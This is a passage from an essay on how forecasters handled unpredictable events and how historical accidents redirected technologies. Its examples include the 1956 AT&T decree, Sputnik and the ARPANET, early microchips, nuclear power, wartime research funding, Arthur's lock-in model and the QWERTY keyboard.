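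They wrote that almost any day might bring a crisis or unexpected event that diverted current tendencies. Over any period of decades, at least one such shift was likely, "and probably several". Beyond about ten years, the assumption of no grave surprises became "increasingly untenable". In his introduction to the book, Bell also conceded that nobody pretends to predict single events, because these are "often contingent and even irrational", and that the turning points in the lives of people and nations are unpredictable too. He defended the project as a sketch of the limits within which events occur, such as a society's resources and customs.

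Kahn and Wiener were much less cautious about their list of 100 technical innovations, which they considered very likely by 2000. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers several readings of this remark and favors the one in which they expected 90 to 95 percent of the items to come true. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so the items on the main list should have had probabilities above 83 percent.

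### The odds of an uninterrupted trend

Kahn and Wiener did not say how often turning points occur, but a simple model illustrates what their warning implies. Suppose that turning points occur at random, at an average rate of *h* a year. Divide a period of *T* years into *n* short intervals, each with a chance of about *hT*/*n* of containing a turning point. The chance that none of the intervals contains one is (1 − *hT*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*hT*) as the intervals become shorter.

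If redirecting events happen once every 15 years on average, the chance of none is exp(−2.2), or about 11 percent, over 33 years and exp(−0.2), or about 82 percent, over three years. A company planning its next factory can therefore usually ignore such events, but someone forecasting the year 2000 from 1967 has to allow for them. The chance of two or more events in 33 years is about 65 percent, so an average gap of 15 years is a reasonable translation of "probably several".

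| Average gap between events | Chance of none in 3 years | In 10 years | In 33 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 82% | 51% | 11% |
| 33 years | 91% | 74% | 37% |
| 100 years | 97% | 90% | 72% |

These figures depend on several assumptions, including that events occur at a constant rate and independently of each other. Kahn and Wiener, however, were willing to bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the century would bring fewer big surprises than either of the first two. One war may also set off several changes at once, and if events cluster this way, long quiet periods are more common than the formula implies.

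Nobody knows the true rate, either, and this uncertainty makes a long period without events more likely. If the average gap is equally likely to be 10 years or 30, the mean rate is still one event per 15 years, but the chance of none in 33 years rises from 11 to 18 percent. Forecasters can also avoid many events by making narrower claims. If only one redirecting event in three affects a particular technology, there is a 48 percent chance that none will affect it in 33 years.

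A technology may still arrive after being disturbed, so 48 percent is not an estimate of how many items on Kahn and Wiener's list should have come true. But their confidence in the list is hard to reconcile with their warning about turning points unless they believed that turning points would rarely affect technology. The formula gives only the chance of an interruption, so it cannot show whether they were right.

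### Scenarios, from Kahn to Shell

Kahn also used scenarios to work with events he could not predict. At RAND in the 1950s, he wrote plausible stories about nuclear war to confront military planners with their own assumptions and the possible results of their decisions. He warned that a scenario "ought not to be used as a predictive device". He compared the analyst to someone describing the important horses in a race rather than trying to pick the winner. A horse could be important because it was likely to win or because the payoff would be spectacular if it did.

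This suggested a different use for studies of the future. Kahn and Wiener wanted policymakers to cope with "whatever future actually arises", and recommended more flexible systems and programmes. A planner who accepts this advice needs only to find a decision that works tolerably well in several futures, without knowing which turning point will come.

In the late 1960s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted the approach. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, report that Shell's top executives were slow to accept the idea of mentally rehearsing events they had not considered. One planner called it "planning as learning". The exercises led the company to take seriously a possible interruption in oil supplies from the Middle East. According to Rejeski and Olson, Shell therefore diversified its sources before the 1973-74 embargo and was later better prepared than its competitors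 for the fall in oil prices in the 1980s.

There are good reasons to doubt how much of this the scenarios achieved. Rejeski and Olson do not say how much of its supply Shell moved, and oil companies had other motives for looking outside the Middle East. Shell and its partner BP had found oil in Nigeria in 1956, long before Shell took up scenarios. Trouble with the producing countries was also not hard to imagine by 1973, since Libya had forced the companies to pay more in 1970 and the Gulf states had done the same in 1971. Before crediting the scenarios, we would need to know what Shell would have done without them, or at least how it differed from rivals that read the same news. The story may also have survived because it is a success, since a company whose scenarios missed the embargo would have had little reason to publicise them.

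Even on the favourable account, Shell's planners were dealing with a danger they could name, as RAND's war panel had been. Scenarios can prepare an organisation for several such dangers at once, but they help less with discoveries like X-rays, because people cannot write a story about something they have no concept of. Shell also wanted to protect its oil business, so it had no need to work out which technologies an embargo might encourage others to build.

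### Contingent politics and dependable technology

Kahn, Wiener, Bell and Clarke all described contingency plainly, but apart from the scenarios, they had no way of putting it into a forecast. *Toward the Year 2000* (Bell, Bowie and colleagues, 1967), which records the discussions of Bell's commission, shows how little method they had. Bell wrote there that no reliable methods of prediction existed, "even in technology", and complained that most forecasting simply extrapolated a series of past figures. When the political scientist Fred Iklé urged the members to improve the art of prediction, Bell answered that for the work they were beginning they would gain more from a speculative leap, as long as they remembered where they had started.

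A warning in the text was a poor substitute for a method because readers could ignore it. The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave the commission an example. In 1935 government planners forecast that there would be 165 million Americans by 1990, but there were already 190 million by 1965. The man in charge had said that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. According to Revelle, everybody accepted the forecast and ignored the condition.

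Kahn and Wiener were so confident about their 100 innovations probably because they expected accidents to happen mainly in politics, not because they lacked a method. When Kahn sorted the factors that shape the future by predictability, he put technology among the slowly changing ones, along with population and natural resources. His "accidental" category contained the outcomes of wars and revolutions, natural disasters and certain kinds of personalities. Bell, too, thought that America's relations with the rest of the world were the hardest source of change to predict.

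Clarke made the sharpest distinction between what could and could not be predicted, even though he had written so much about unforeseeable discoveries. In his introduction, which Arsov reproduces from the 1999 edition, he limited himself to technology because he believed it was the only field where prediction was possible. He thought some general laws governed extrapolation in science but not in politics or economics, which he hoped would matter less in future.

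This separation works only if political accidents don't change technology's course. In his foreword to the 1999 edition, Clarke acknowledged a case in which they had. He wrote that he had never expected people to reach the Moon and then abandon it, and that he could not say when they would return, because that depended "on politics and economics as much as on technology".

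## 1956 to 1979: events that changed which technologies were built

Between 1956 and 1979, several outside events may have changed the course of technologies other than space travel: the settlement of a lawsuit, the launch of a Soviet satellite, government orders for expensive microchips, an oil embargo and an accident at a power station. There is little good evidence of what engineers would have built without these events. The evidence is best for the lawsuit, because the settlement applied to a known set of patents that economists could compare with others.

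### The settlement that opened Bell's patents

In 1956 the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90 percent of American telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947. The US government had sued these companies, known as the Bell System, in January 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split it into three competing firms and make AT&T buy equipment by competitive bidding. Because these demands concerned the telephone business, a forecaster would have expected any effect on technology to be in telephones.

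The Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs for military research, and in 1952, during the Korean War, it helped AT&T get the case frozen. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his attorney general asked AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T offered to license its patents. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree that left Western Electric inside the Bell System. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, which made up 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. In 1959 a congressional subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because the monopoly in telephone equipment had survived.

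Investors do not seem to have expected such mild terms. In early 1954, when the attorney general met AT&T's managers to discuss a settlement, AT&T's shares gained about 11 percent relative to those of other large companies. A different president or a less insistent Department of Defense might well have led to a break-up.

Well over half of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, examined whether other companies built on Bell's patents more once they were free. They counted citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents that other owners had published in the same year and the same technical class, and that had received the same number of citations before 1949. They then compared how the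 two groups changed. These are the average citations per patent per year from companies other than the owner, worked out from their estimates:

| | 1949 to 1954 | 1955 to 1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Citations to both groups of patents declined because inventors cite old patents less often. If citations to Bell's patents had declined as much as citations to the others, Bell's patents would have received 0.115 citations a year in the second period. They received 0.020 more than that, a difference of 17 percent.

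The comparison is convincing only if nothing else happened to Bell's technologies at the same time. Four companies provide a check because they gained nothing from the decree. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licensing agreements with Bell, and the fourth company shared a patent pool with it. A general boom in electronics should have affected these companies too, but Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in citations from them. The increase came mostly from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else.

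They found no increase in telecommunications. A rival could now use Bell's inventions without paying, but Bell's operating companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The working paper dates the divergence in citations to 1955, when companies could already have known what was coming, while the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the journal version, dates it to 1956.

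The difference in citations had disappeared by about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. The decree therefore gave other inventors free use of a typical patent about four years early, which is an effect on pace. Some evidence suggests a longer effect. Total patenting grew 25 percent more over five years in fields with freed patents than in similar fields without them, and the difference kept growing after that. If new firms became established in those fields, a temporary advantage may have had permanent results.

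The ban on other businesses is more likely to have changed technology's direction. Bell Labs moved its research towards telecommunications, the only field where AT&T could sell products. When its researchers wrote the Unix operating system in 1969, AT&T could not easily sell it as a business and licensed it cheaply to universities. Students and staff there modified it and shared their changes, and many later operating systems descend from it or imitate it. Nobody has tested the ban's effect the way Watzinger and colleagues tested the effect of the patents, but AT&T probably would not have licensed Unix so cheaply if it had been free to sell it.

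### From Sputnik to a computer network

In July 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, and the Soviet Union said the same a few days later, so the first satellite was not a technological surprise. Americans were shocked in October 1957 because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik before the United States had launched a satellite, and did it with a rocket that could also carry a bomb to the United States. An engineer extrapolating from the performance of earlier rockets might have predicted the launch to within a year or two, but the political reaction was much harder to predict.

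The Department of Defense responded to Sputnik by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to run its space and missile research. Within two years ARPA had lost most of its space projects to the new civilian space agency, NASA, and to the armed services. It survived on other work, including missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. In 1961 it also took over research on military command, together with a large computer that the Air Force no longer needed.

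In October 1962 ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider to direct this research. Licklider, a psychologist, had argued in 1960 that people and computers should work together in conversation, at a time when most users handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results. He used the command budget to pay universities for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. In 1963 he sent his grant holders a memo about connecting their machines, addressed to the "Intergalactic Computer Network". Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, had three terminals in his room for three distant computers that could not communicate with each other. He got funding for a network, and by the end of 1969 the ARPANET linked four sites.

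The ARPANET came about through many accidents, but a general computer network could have been likely even if the path that led to it was not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it took five uncertain steps to get from Sputnik to the ARPANET and that each had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence would be 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. If there were also two other independent routes to a general computer network, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the three would succeed would be 1 − (0.83 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 79 percent.

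Long-distance computer networks could have developed by other routes. In the early 1960s, Paul Baran at RAND worked out how to send messages in small blocks through a network with no centre, so that it could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently had the same idea in 1965, called the blocks "packets" and built a small network. So many organisations owned computers by 1970 that somebody would have connected them over long distances.

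It is less certain that the result would have resembled the internet. *Pondering the Unpredictability of the Sociotechnical System* (Lucky, 1991), an essay by a telecommunications engineer, describes two networks with a different history. Britain's Prestel used a television set and a telephone line to bring news, share prices and shopping into the home. In free trials of such systems, people said they would pay about $10 a month, but few did once they were charged. The French government paid to put small terminals for a similar system, Minitel, into millions of homes. In both countries the telephone authority ran the network, and households used it mainly to look things up and buy things. The ARPANET, by contrast, connected computers whose owners could try out new uses without asking a telephone company.

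France's Minitel shows that a rich country could adopt a different kind of network and use it for decades. But the internet, which grew out of the ARPANET, eventually replaced Minitel, so the French case is not evidence of what would have happened without the ARPANET. Sputnik probably brought computer networks forward by some years and made an open design more likely. Its effect on spaceflight is much clearer. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, after the Soviet Union had also put the first person into orbit, and Congress probably would not have paid for one without Soviet competition.

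### The first customers for microchips

In the late 1950s, engineers knew that wiring together thousands of separate transistors by hand was slow and unreliable, but disagreed about the solution. The US Army backed "micro-modules", stacks of tiny components of a standard shape, and the Air Force backed an ambitious scheme called molecular electronics. Two companies developed the integrated circuit, which puts several components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce designed a more practical version at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1959.

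The lawsuit against AT&T helped these companies. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who worked with Noyce at Fairchild and later founded Intel with him. Moore thought the 1949 suit had allowed an independent chip industry "to really get started", because it led Bell Labs to license liberally and to let its people leave for other firms. He was well placed to know, but he was recalling events decades later. Bell began licensing the transistor in 1952, under the threat of the lawsuit and before any decree. Watzinger and colleagues concluded from a separate case study that the suit made transistor technology spread faster, which is again a claim about pace.

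The first integrated circuits cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, so few commercial customers wanted them. Two government programmes, the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile, wanted them because they needed small, light and reliable computers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed Apollo's guidance computer around Fairchild's circuit, and Texas Instruments was a main supplier for Minuteman II. According to the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, military and space programmes bought all the integrated circuits that American firms made in 1962, at an average price of $50. By 1968 their share had fallen to 37 percent and the price to $2.33.

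Tilton's figures imply that output rose from about 80,000 circuits a year to about 134 million, which is nearly 11 doublings, and that the price fell by about 25 percent with each doubling. Economists describe this pattern with the formula *P* = *P*₀(*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*), where *P* is the price, *Q* the output and *b* the speed of the decline, here about 0.41. If the price falls because factories learn from practice, then the customers who paid $50 for a circuit helped make the $2 circuit possible. Learning is probably only part of the explanation, because engineers were also improving the process for other reasons, and falling prices also increased output.

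Without Apollo and Minuteman, the industry would have had to look for customers who would pay a high price for small size, such as hearing-aid makers, and it would have grown more slowly. It probably would not have given up, because Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented the integrated circuit before either programme ordered any, and micro-modules had no comparable way of getting cheaper. Integrated circuits would therefore still have won without the government buyers, though perhaps several years later.

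Intel's first microprocessor also began with an order, this time from a commercial customer. Noyce and Moore founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked it to make a set of specialised chips for a range of calculators. Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, thought the set too complicated for a small company and proposed one general-purpose processor instead, which programs stored in memory would adapt to each calculator. Federico Faggin led the detailed design, with help from Busicom's Masatoshi Shima. Busicom had exclusive rights to the chip but let Intel sell it to others in return for lower prices. Intel put the chip, the 4004, on the market in November 1971.

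If Busicom had gone to another supplier or kept its exclusive rights, Intel might have remained a memory company for longer, but the microprocessor would have arrived at almost the same time. Texas Instruments was also developing a single-chip processor, and Intel was developing another for a computer terminal maker. That second Intel order led to the 8008 of 1972, and the processors in most later personal computers descend from the 8008, not the 4004. The evidence that Busicom's order did not redirect the technology is about as strong as historical evidence gets, because several teams were converging on the same device within months of each other.

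### Oil, reactors and the end of cheap nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Official forecasts were more moderate, but in the early 1970s the commission still expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. It had just over 100.

People usually blame two events for this kind of miss. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, and the world price of oil roughly quadrupled in a few months. In March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and reduced the cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Lucky includes both among the "cataclysmic events" that change what a society wants. People began to want fuel efficiency after the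 embargo and turned away from nuclear power after the accident.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 could not have caused the collapse in American reactor orders, because the collapse had already happened. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978.

The costs had gone wrong earlier still. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, compared what utilities expected to pay for their reactors with what they paid in the end. Its 2008 figures, in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and without interest, include these:

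| Construction began | Expected cost | Actual cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 to 1967 | 612 | 1,279 | 109% |
| 1968 to 1969 | 741 | 2,180 | 194% |
| 1970 to 1971 | 829 | 2,889 | 248% |
| 1974 to 1975 | 1,263 | 4,817 | 281% |

Utilities finished most of the reactors in the first row before the accident, and these had already cost twice the estimate. Manufacturers had scaled up their designs quickly, with little experience running smaller ones. A 1971 court ruling also required the commission to review each plant's environmental effects, which slowed licensing. The later rows are harder to interpret because many of those reactors were still under construction in 1979. Their overruns combine the earlier problems with the cost of new safety rules after the accident, and the table cannot separate the two.

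The 1973 oil embargo affected nuclear power in the United States more by slowing the growth of electricity demand than by making oil-fired power more expensive. Oil produced only about a sixth of the country's electricity, so reactors had little of it to replace. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in ten years, and utilities ordered power stations to match. After 1973 growth fell to about 3 percent, which adds only 34 percent in ten years, so a utility that had planned to double its capacity now needed about a third of the planned additions. Higher energy prices and the recession that followed the embargo account for much of this slowdown. Interest rates also rose during the decade, which hurt reactors more than other power stations because reactors take so long to build.

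The same embargo had the opposite result in France. In March 1974 the government announced a large reactor programme, and by 1990 France was producing about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. France had little oil or gas of its own, burned a lot of imported oil in power stations, and had a single state-owned utility that could order many reactors of a standard design. French planners had been raising their nuclear targets before the embargo, so it was only part of the cause. Still, the comparison shows that the direction in which a sudden change in the price of oil pushed technology depended on who was buying the power stations and what other fuels they could use.

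The Three Mile Island accident led the US regulator to stop issuing operating licences for about a year and then to require expensive changes, which delayed reactors under construction and led utilities to abandon some of them. The accident may also have kept utilities from ordering reactors again in the 1980s, though high costs and slow growth in demand gave them little reason to. It also persuaded Swedish politicians to hold a referendum in 1980, and voters chose to phase out nuclear power. Sweden closed some reactors but was still running others more than forty years later.

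The clearest withdrawal of public consent came before the accident, in Austria. The country had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to start it. Voters refused by 50.5 percent to 49.5, and Austria has never produced nuclear power. If about 15,000 of the people who voted no had voted yes, the result would have been reversed. Austria might still have closed the plant after a later accident, but it would have had a nuclear industry for a time, and possibly more reactors.

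Lucky noted that each of his cataclysmic events had "many smaller, predictive antecedents". In American nuclear power, such antecedents were the main reason the industry built different power stations from the ones it had planned. Costs were already rising, and the embargo helped to reduce demand.

### Wartime contracts and where invention went

In a single case, other events may explain the outcome. With thousands of research contracts, researchers can compare places and technologies that received more money with those that received less. The largest American example predates these four cases. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, to develop radar, penicillin, rockets and other technologies the Allies needed. Before the war, the government had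 funded very little research outside agriculture. At the wartime peak, it funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced this money through patent records. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD research. Before 1940, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD work grew at the same rate as the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

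Gross and Sampat's leading example is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory. Its patents in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about the old level when the contracts ended, and by 1965 had climbed to more than ten times that level. The second rise came after the wartime money had gone, as new firms started up or moved in and inventors increasingly cited their neighbours. Gross and Sampat found that neither the original contractors nor inventions that built directly on wartime patents explained it. Continued government funding helped but was not necessary.

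This could mean only that inventors moved from one county to another, and Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their comparison of clusters cannot rule that out. They therefore compared the United States with Britain and France. For each country, they measured how much faster patenting grew after the war in OSRD's technologies than in others, then subtracted the British and French difference from the American one. By this measure, American patenting grew over 50 percent more in the most heavily funded fields. American invention had made a lasting move towards electronics and communications.

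The main objection is that the officials might have picked technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that the officials chose projects for their value in the war. For example, the officials preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because they saw rockets as weapons for a later war. Radar made up 6.6 percent of OSRD's patents but only 0.2 percent of American patents between 1933 and 1940. This is a good reply, but a technology that is useful in a war may also have a bright commercial future, and Gross and Sampat could not test for that directly. Britain is an imperfect comparison because it had its own large radar programme, though if anything that should have made the American lead look smaller.

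The study establishes that what one country invented changed, but not that the world would otherwise have ended up with different electronics. Other countries might have developed the same devices later. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 1946 claim that five years of radar work had "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years" is about timing. Gross and Sampat are also cautious about applying the result to the present, since the research system is now much larger and more international than it was in 1940.

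### How events redirect technology

The events in these cases worked through five mechanisms, sometimes several at once:

| Mechanism | Example | Main effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moves to new research | Wartime contracts | Nature of American invention | Strong |
| | ARPA's computing office | Timing of networks, perhaps their openness | Weak |
| Owners lose exclusive rights, or lose the right to enter a market | Bell's free patents | Mostly timing | Strong |
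| | The ban on AT&T's other businesses | Perhaps nature, through Unix | Weak |
| A first buyer appears | Apollo, Minuteman and Busicom | Timing | Fairly strong, because rivals were close |
| Relative prices change | The oil embargo | Nature of power stations, in different directions in different countries | Moderate |
| The public withdraws consent | Zwentendorf | Nature of Austria's power supply | Strong |
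| | Three Mile Island | Mostly confirmed an existing decline | Moderate |

The embargo and the Austrian vote both influenced choices among several workable sources of energy. A country that does not build a reactor can burn coal or gas, dam a river or import electricity, and each choice leads to different equipment that lasts for decades. The orders for chips were different, because by the mid-1960s there was no comparable alternative to the integrated circuit. Events seem more likely to redirect technology when people have several workable options and need a reason to choose among them. They usually have less effect when everyone working on a problem is approaching the same answer. This generalises from a handful of cases, but it also fits the wartime contracts, because physicists and engineers could have worked on many things other than radar.

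Political decisions can also merely delay a technology. Engineers at Bell Labs proposed cellular telephones in 1947 and worked out a high-capacity system by the early 1970s. According to Lucky, arguments over federal policy then held it up for years. An expensive market study predicted that only a small group of customers would want a cellular telephone and that they would buy one at any price. But when the disputes ended, the public bought them in large numbers.

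Some forecasts from these years failed without such an event. Bell's Picturephone, which added a picture to a telephone call, met its targets for cost and schedule and went on sale in 1971 for about $125 a month. Bell's market studies had predicted that it would spread like a contagious disease, slowly at first and then very fast, but the fast growth never came. No embargo or court case interfered. Lucky thought the picture added too little to a conversation to justify the intrusion.

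Forecasters in 1964 could not have known that Austria would vote against its reactor or that Busicom would order calculator chips from Intel, but for each item on their lists they could have asked who might pay for it, who owned the rights, who would buy the first expensive version, which price it depended on and whose permission it needed. Gordon and Helmer came close to asking who might pay when they asked their weapons panel to imagine a crash programme, but they used the answers only to adjust the predicted dates.

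## Whether small events can fix the direction of a technology

Busicom's order probably changed little because several other teams were already close to the microprocessor. Sociologists had long before built a general theory on similar cases. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and they said further research could extend it considerably (quoted on the website Heleo). Kelly (2010) reproduces some of their examples, including five men who each claimed to have invented the steamboat and at least six who claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

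By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases of duplicated discovery. His list is no evidence about discoveries that only one person made, but he thought many of those would have been duplicated too, because scientists usually stop working on a problem when they read that a rival has solved it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because a duplicated discovery counts in its favour and an unduplicated one does not count against it.

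If Merton was right, removing one inventor from history would delay an invention but not prevent it. This leaves open what happens when inventors produce several machines for the same job and people have to choose between them.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where people have just acquired cars and may drive on either side of the road. At first they use both sides. Once enough drivers happen to choose one side, everyone else joins them for safety. Nobody could have predicted which side everyone would end up using, and its adoption does not mean that it was better.

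Economists resisted the idea that small events can fix the direction of a technology. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to get into a journal. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts over 13,000 citations of the published version, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

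In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. There are equal numbers of two types of adopter. Type R naturally prefers A, and type S prefers B. They arrive one at a time in random order, as their old machines wear out. Each must choose immediately and keep the choice. Every adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters, for example because manufacturers learn how to improve it. If *n*A and *n*B people have already chosen A and B, the technologies are worth this much to the next adopter:

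| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *a*R + *r* × *n*A | *b*R + *r* × *n*B |
| Type S | *a*S + *s* × *n*A | *b*S + *s* × *n*B |

*a*R is larger than *b*R because type R prefers A when nobody has adopted either, and *b*S is larger than *a*S. *r* and *s* are the value of each earlier adoption.

R adopters choose B when its popularity outweighs their natural preference for A, which happens when *n*B − *n*A is greater than (*a*R − *b*R)/*r*. Suppose the preference is worth 2 units and each earlier adoption adds 0.1. R adopters then switch to B once it leads by more than 2/0.1, or 20, adoptions. If S adopters prefer B equally strongly, they switch to A once it leads by more than 20.

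Until one technology gets 21 adoptions ahead, every R chooses A and every S chooses B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on a fair coin. After that, both types choose the leading technology and its lead grows with every adoption, a state called lock-in.

Each technology has an even chance of winning. By the standard result for a fair coin, lock-in takes an average of 21 × 21, or 441, adoptions. If it happens then, the winner has 231 adopters and the loser 210, which gives the winner a share of just over 52 percent. A market researcher looking at those sales would probably call the contest undecided. After another 4,410 adoptions, all going to the winner, its share would be 96 percent.

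When A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (21 + *d*)/42. If an R had arrived in place of an S at any point before lock-in, A's lead would have been two larger and its chance of winning about 5 percentage points (2/42) higher. Each early adopter therefore has only a 1 in 21 chance of having decided the contest. A lead of 10 raises A's chance to 74 percent, but building that lead takes at least ten adoptions. So a technology's direction can depend heavily on chance even though a historian could not find one event that redirected it.

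Arthur used "historical small events" to mean events outside an observer's knowledge, such as the dates when particular machines wear out, so his argument does not require true randomness. Someone who knew all these dates could predict the winner, but a forecaster who knew only what people wanted and how quickly the technologies improved could predict only that one would take over and give the odds. If R's preference for A were worth 4 units instead of 2, B would need a lead of 41 to win, and A's chance would rise from 50 percent to 41/62, or 66 percent.

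These results depend on increasing returns. If adoption does not affect a technology's value, nobody switches. After 10,000 adoptions, one technology will typically be about 100 ahead, which gives it only about 50.5 percent of the market. If adoption makes a technology less valuable, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, people turn to whichever option is behind, and the market again divides evenly. Early accidents have no lasting effect on market shares in either case.

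Increasing returns can also be too small for one technology to drive out the other. Suppose each technology stops improving after 15 adoptions. Its advantage from popularity can never exceed 1.5 units, which is less than the natural preference of 2 units, so both technologies survive. To apply the model to a real case, one has to show that the benefits of joining the majority were large compared with the differences in what people wanted.

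Lock-in can happen without an accident. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each adoption, and B is worth 6 plus 0.2. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. If everyone had chosen B instead, it would have been as good as A after 40 adoptions and better after that. This outcome is wasteful, but anyone who knew the figures could have predicted it.

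### The typewriter keyboard

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. He applied for a patent in 1867. His machine had metal bars that swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. Bars that moved in quick succession tended to jam, and the machine would then print the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look.

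Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce jams. The arms manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, quickly using only that row.

There were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other manufacturers found ways to keep typebars from jamming, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer it as an option.

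David attributed this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and learning a layout was worth more to typists if many offices used it. These two effects provided the increasing returns. Typists also found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that competition led the industry to standardise on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. According to David, the experiments showed that retraining typists on this keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

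The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert at the time of the tests and may have run them himself. In 1956 Earle Strong tested the keyboards again for the US General Services Administration. The typists he retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. He then gave further training to both these typists and a group of QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY group improved more. Some later studies credited Dvorak's layout with a small advantage, often of 10 percent or less. If the layout saves 5 percent of typing time, a typist needs about 2,000 hours of typing, roughly a year of full-time work, to recover 100 hours of retraining.

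In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Neil Kay also denied that the layout was an accident. He examined QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, and found that each was an efficient response to its users' needs and the technical problems of its time.

These criticisms badly weaken David's claim that the industry chose the wrong keyboard, but they do less damage to the claim that history decided which keyboard won. If QWERTY and its rivals were about equally good, quality cannot explain why one of them won, and an early lead becomes a better explanation. If QWERTY won because it suited the machines of the 1870s, it still remained in use after those machines were gone. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in. People adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, and when circumstances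 change they have too much invested in it to switch.

However, little else depended on which keyboard became standard. With a different one, people would still have typed letters and programmed computers in much the same way.

### Why most reactors use ordinary water

The choice of a nuclear reactor design had larger consequences. A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat out of the core, and usually a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers also built power reactors with graphite moderators and carbon dioxide coolant, and others that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Roughly four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use light water.

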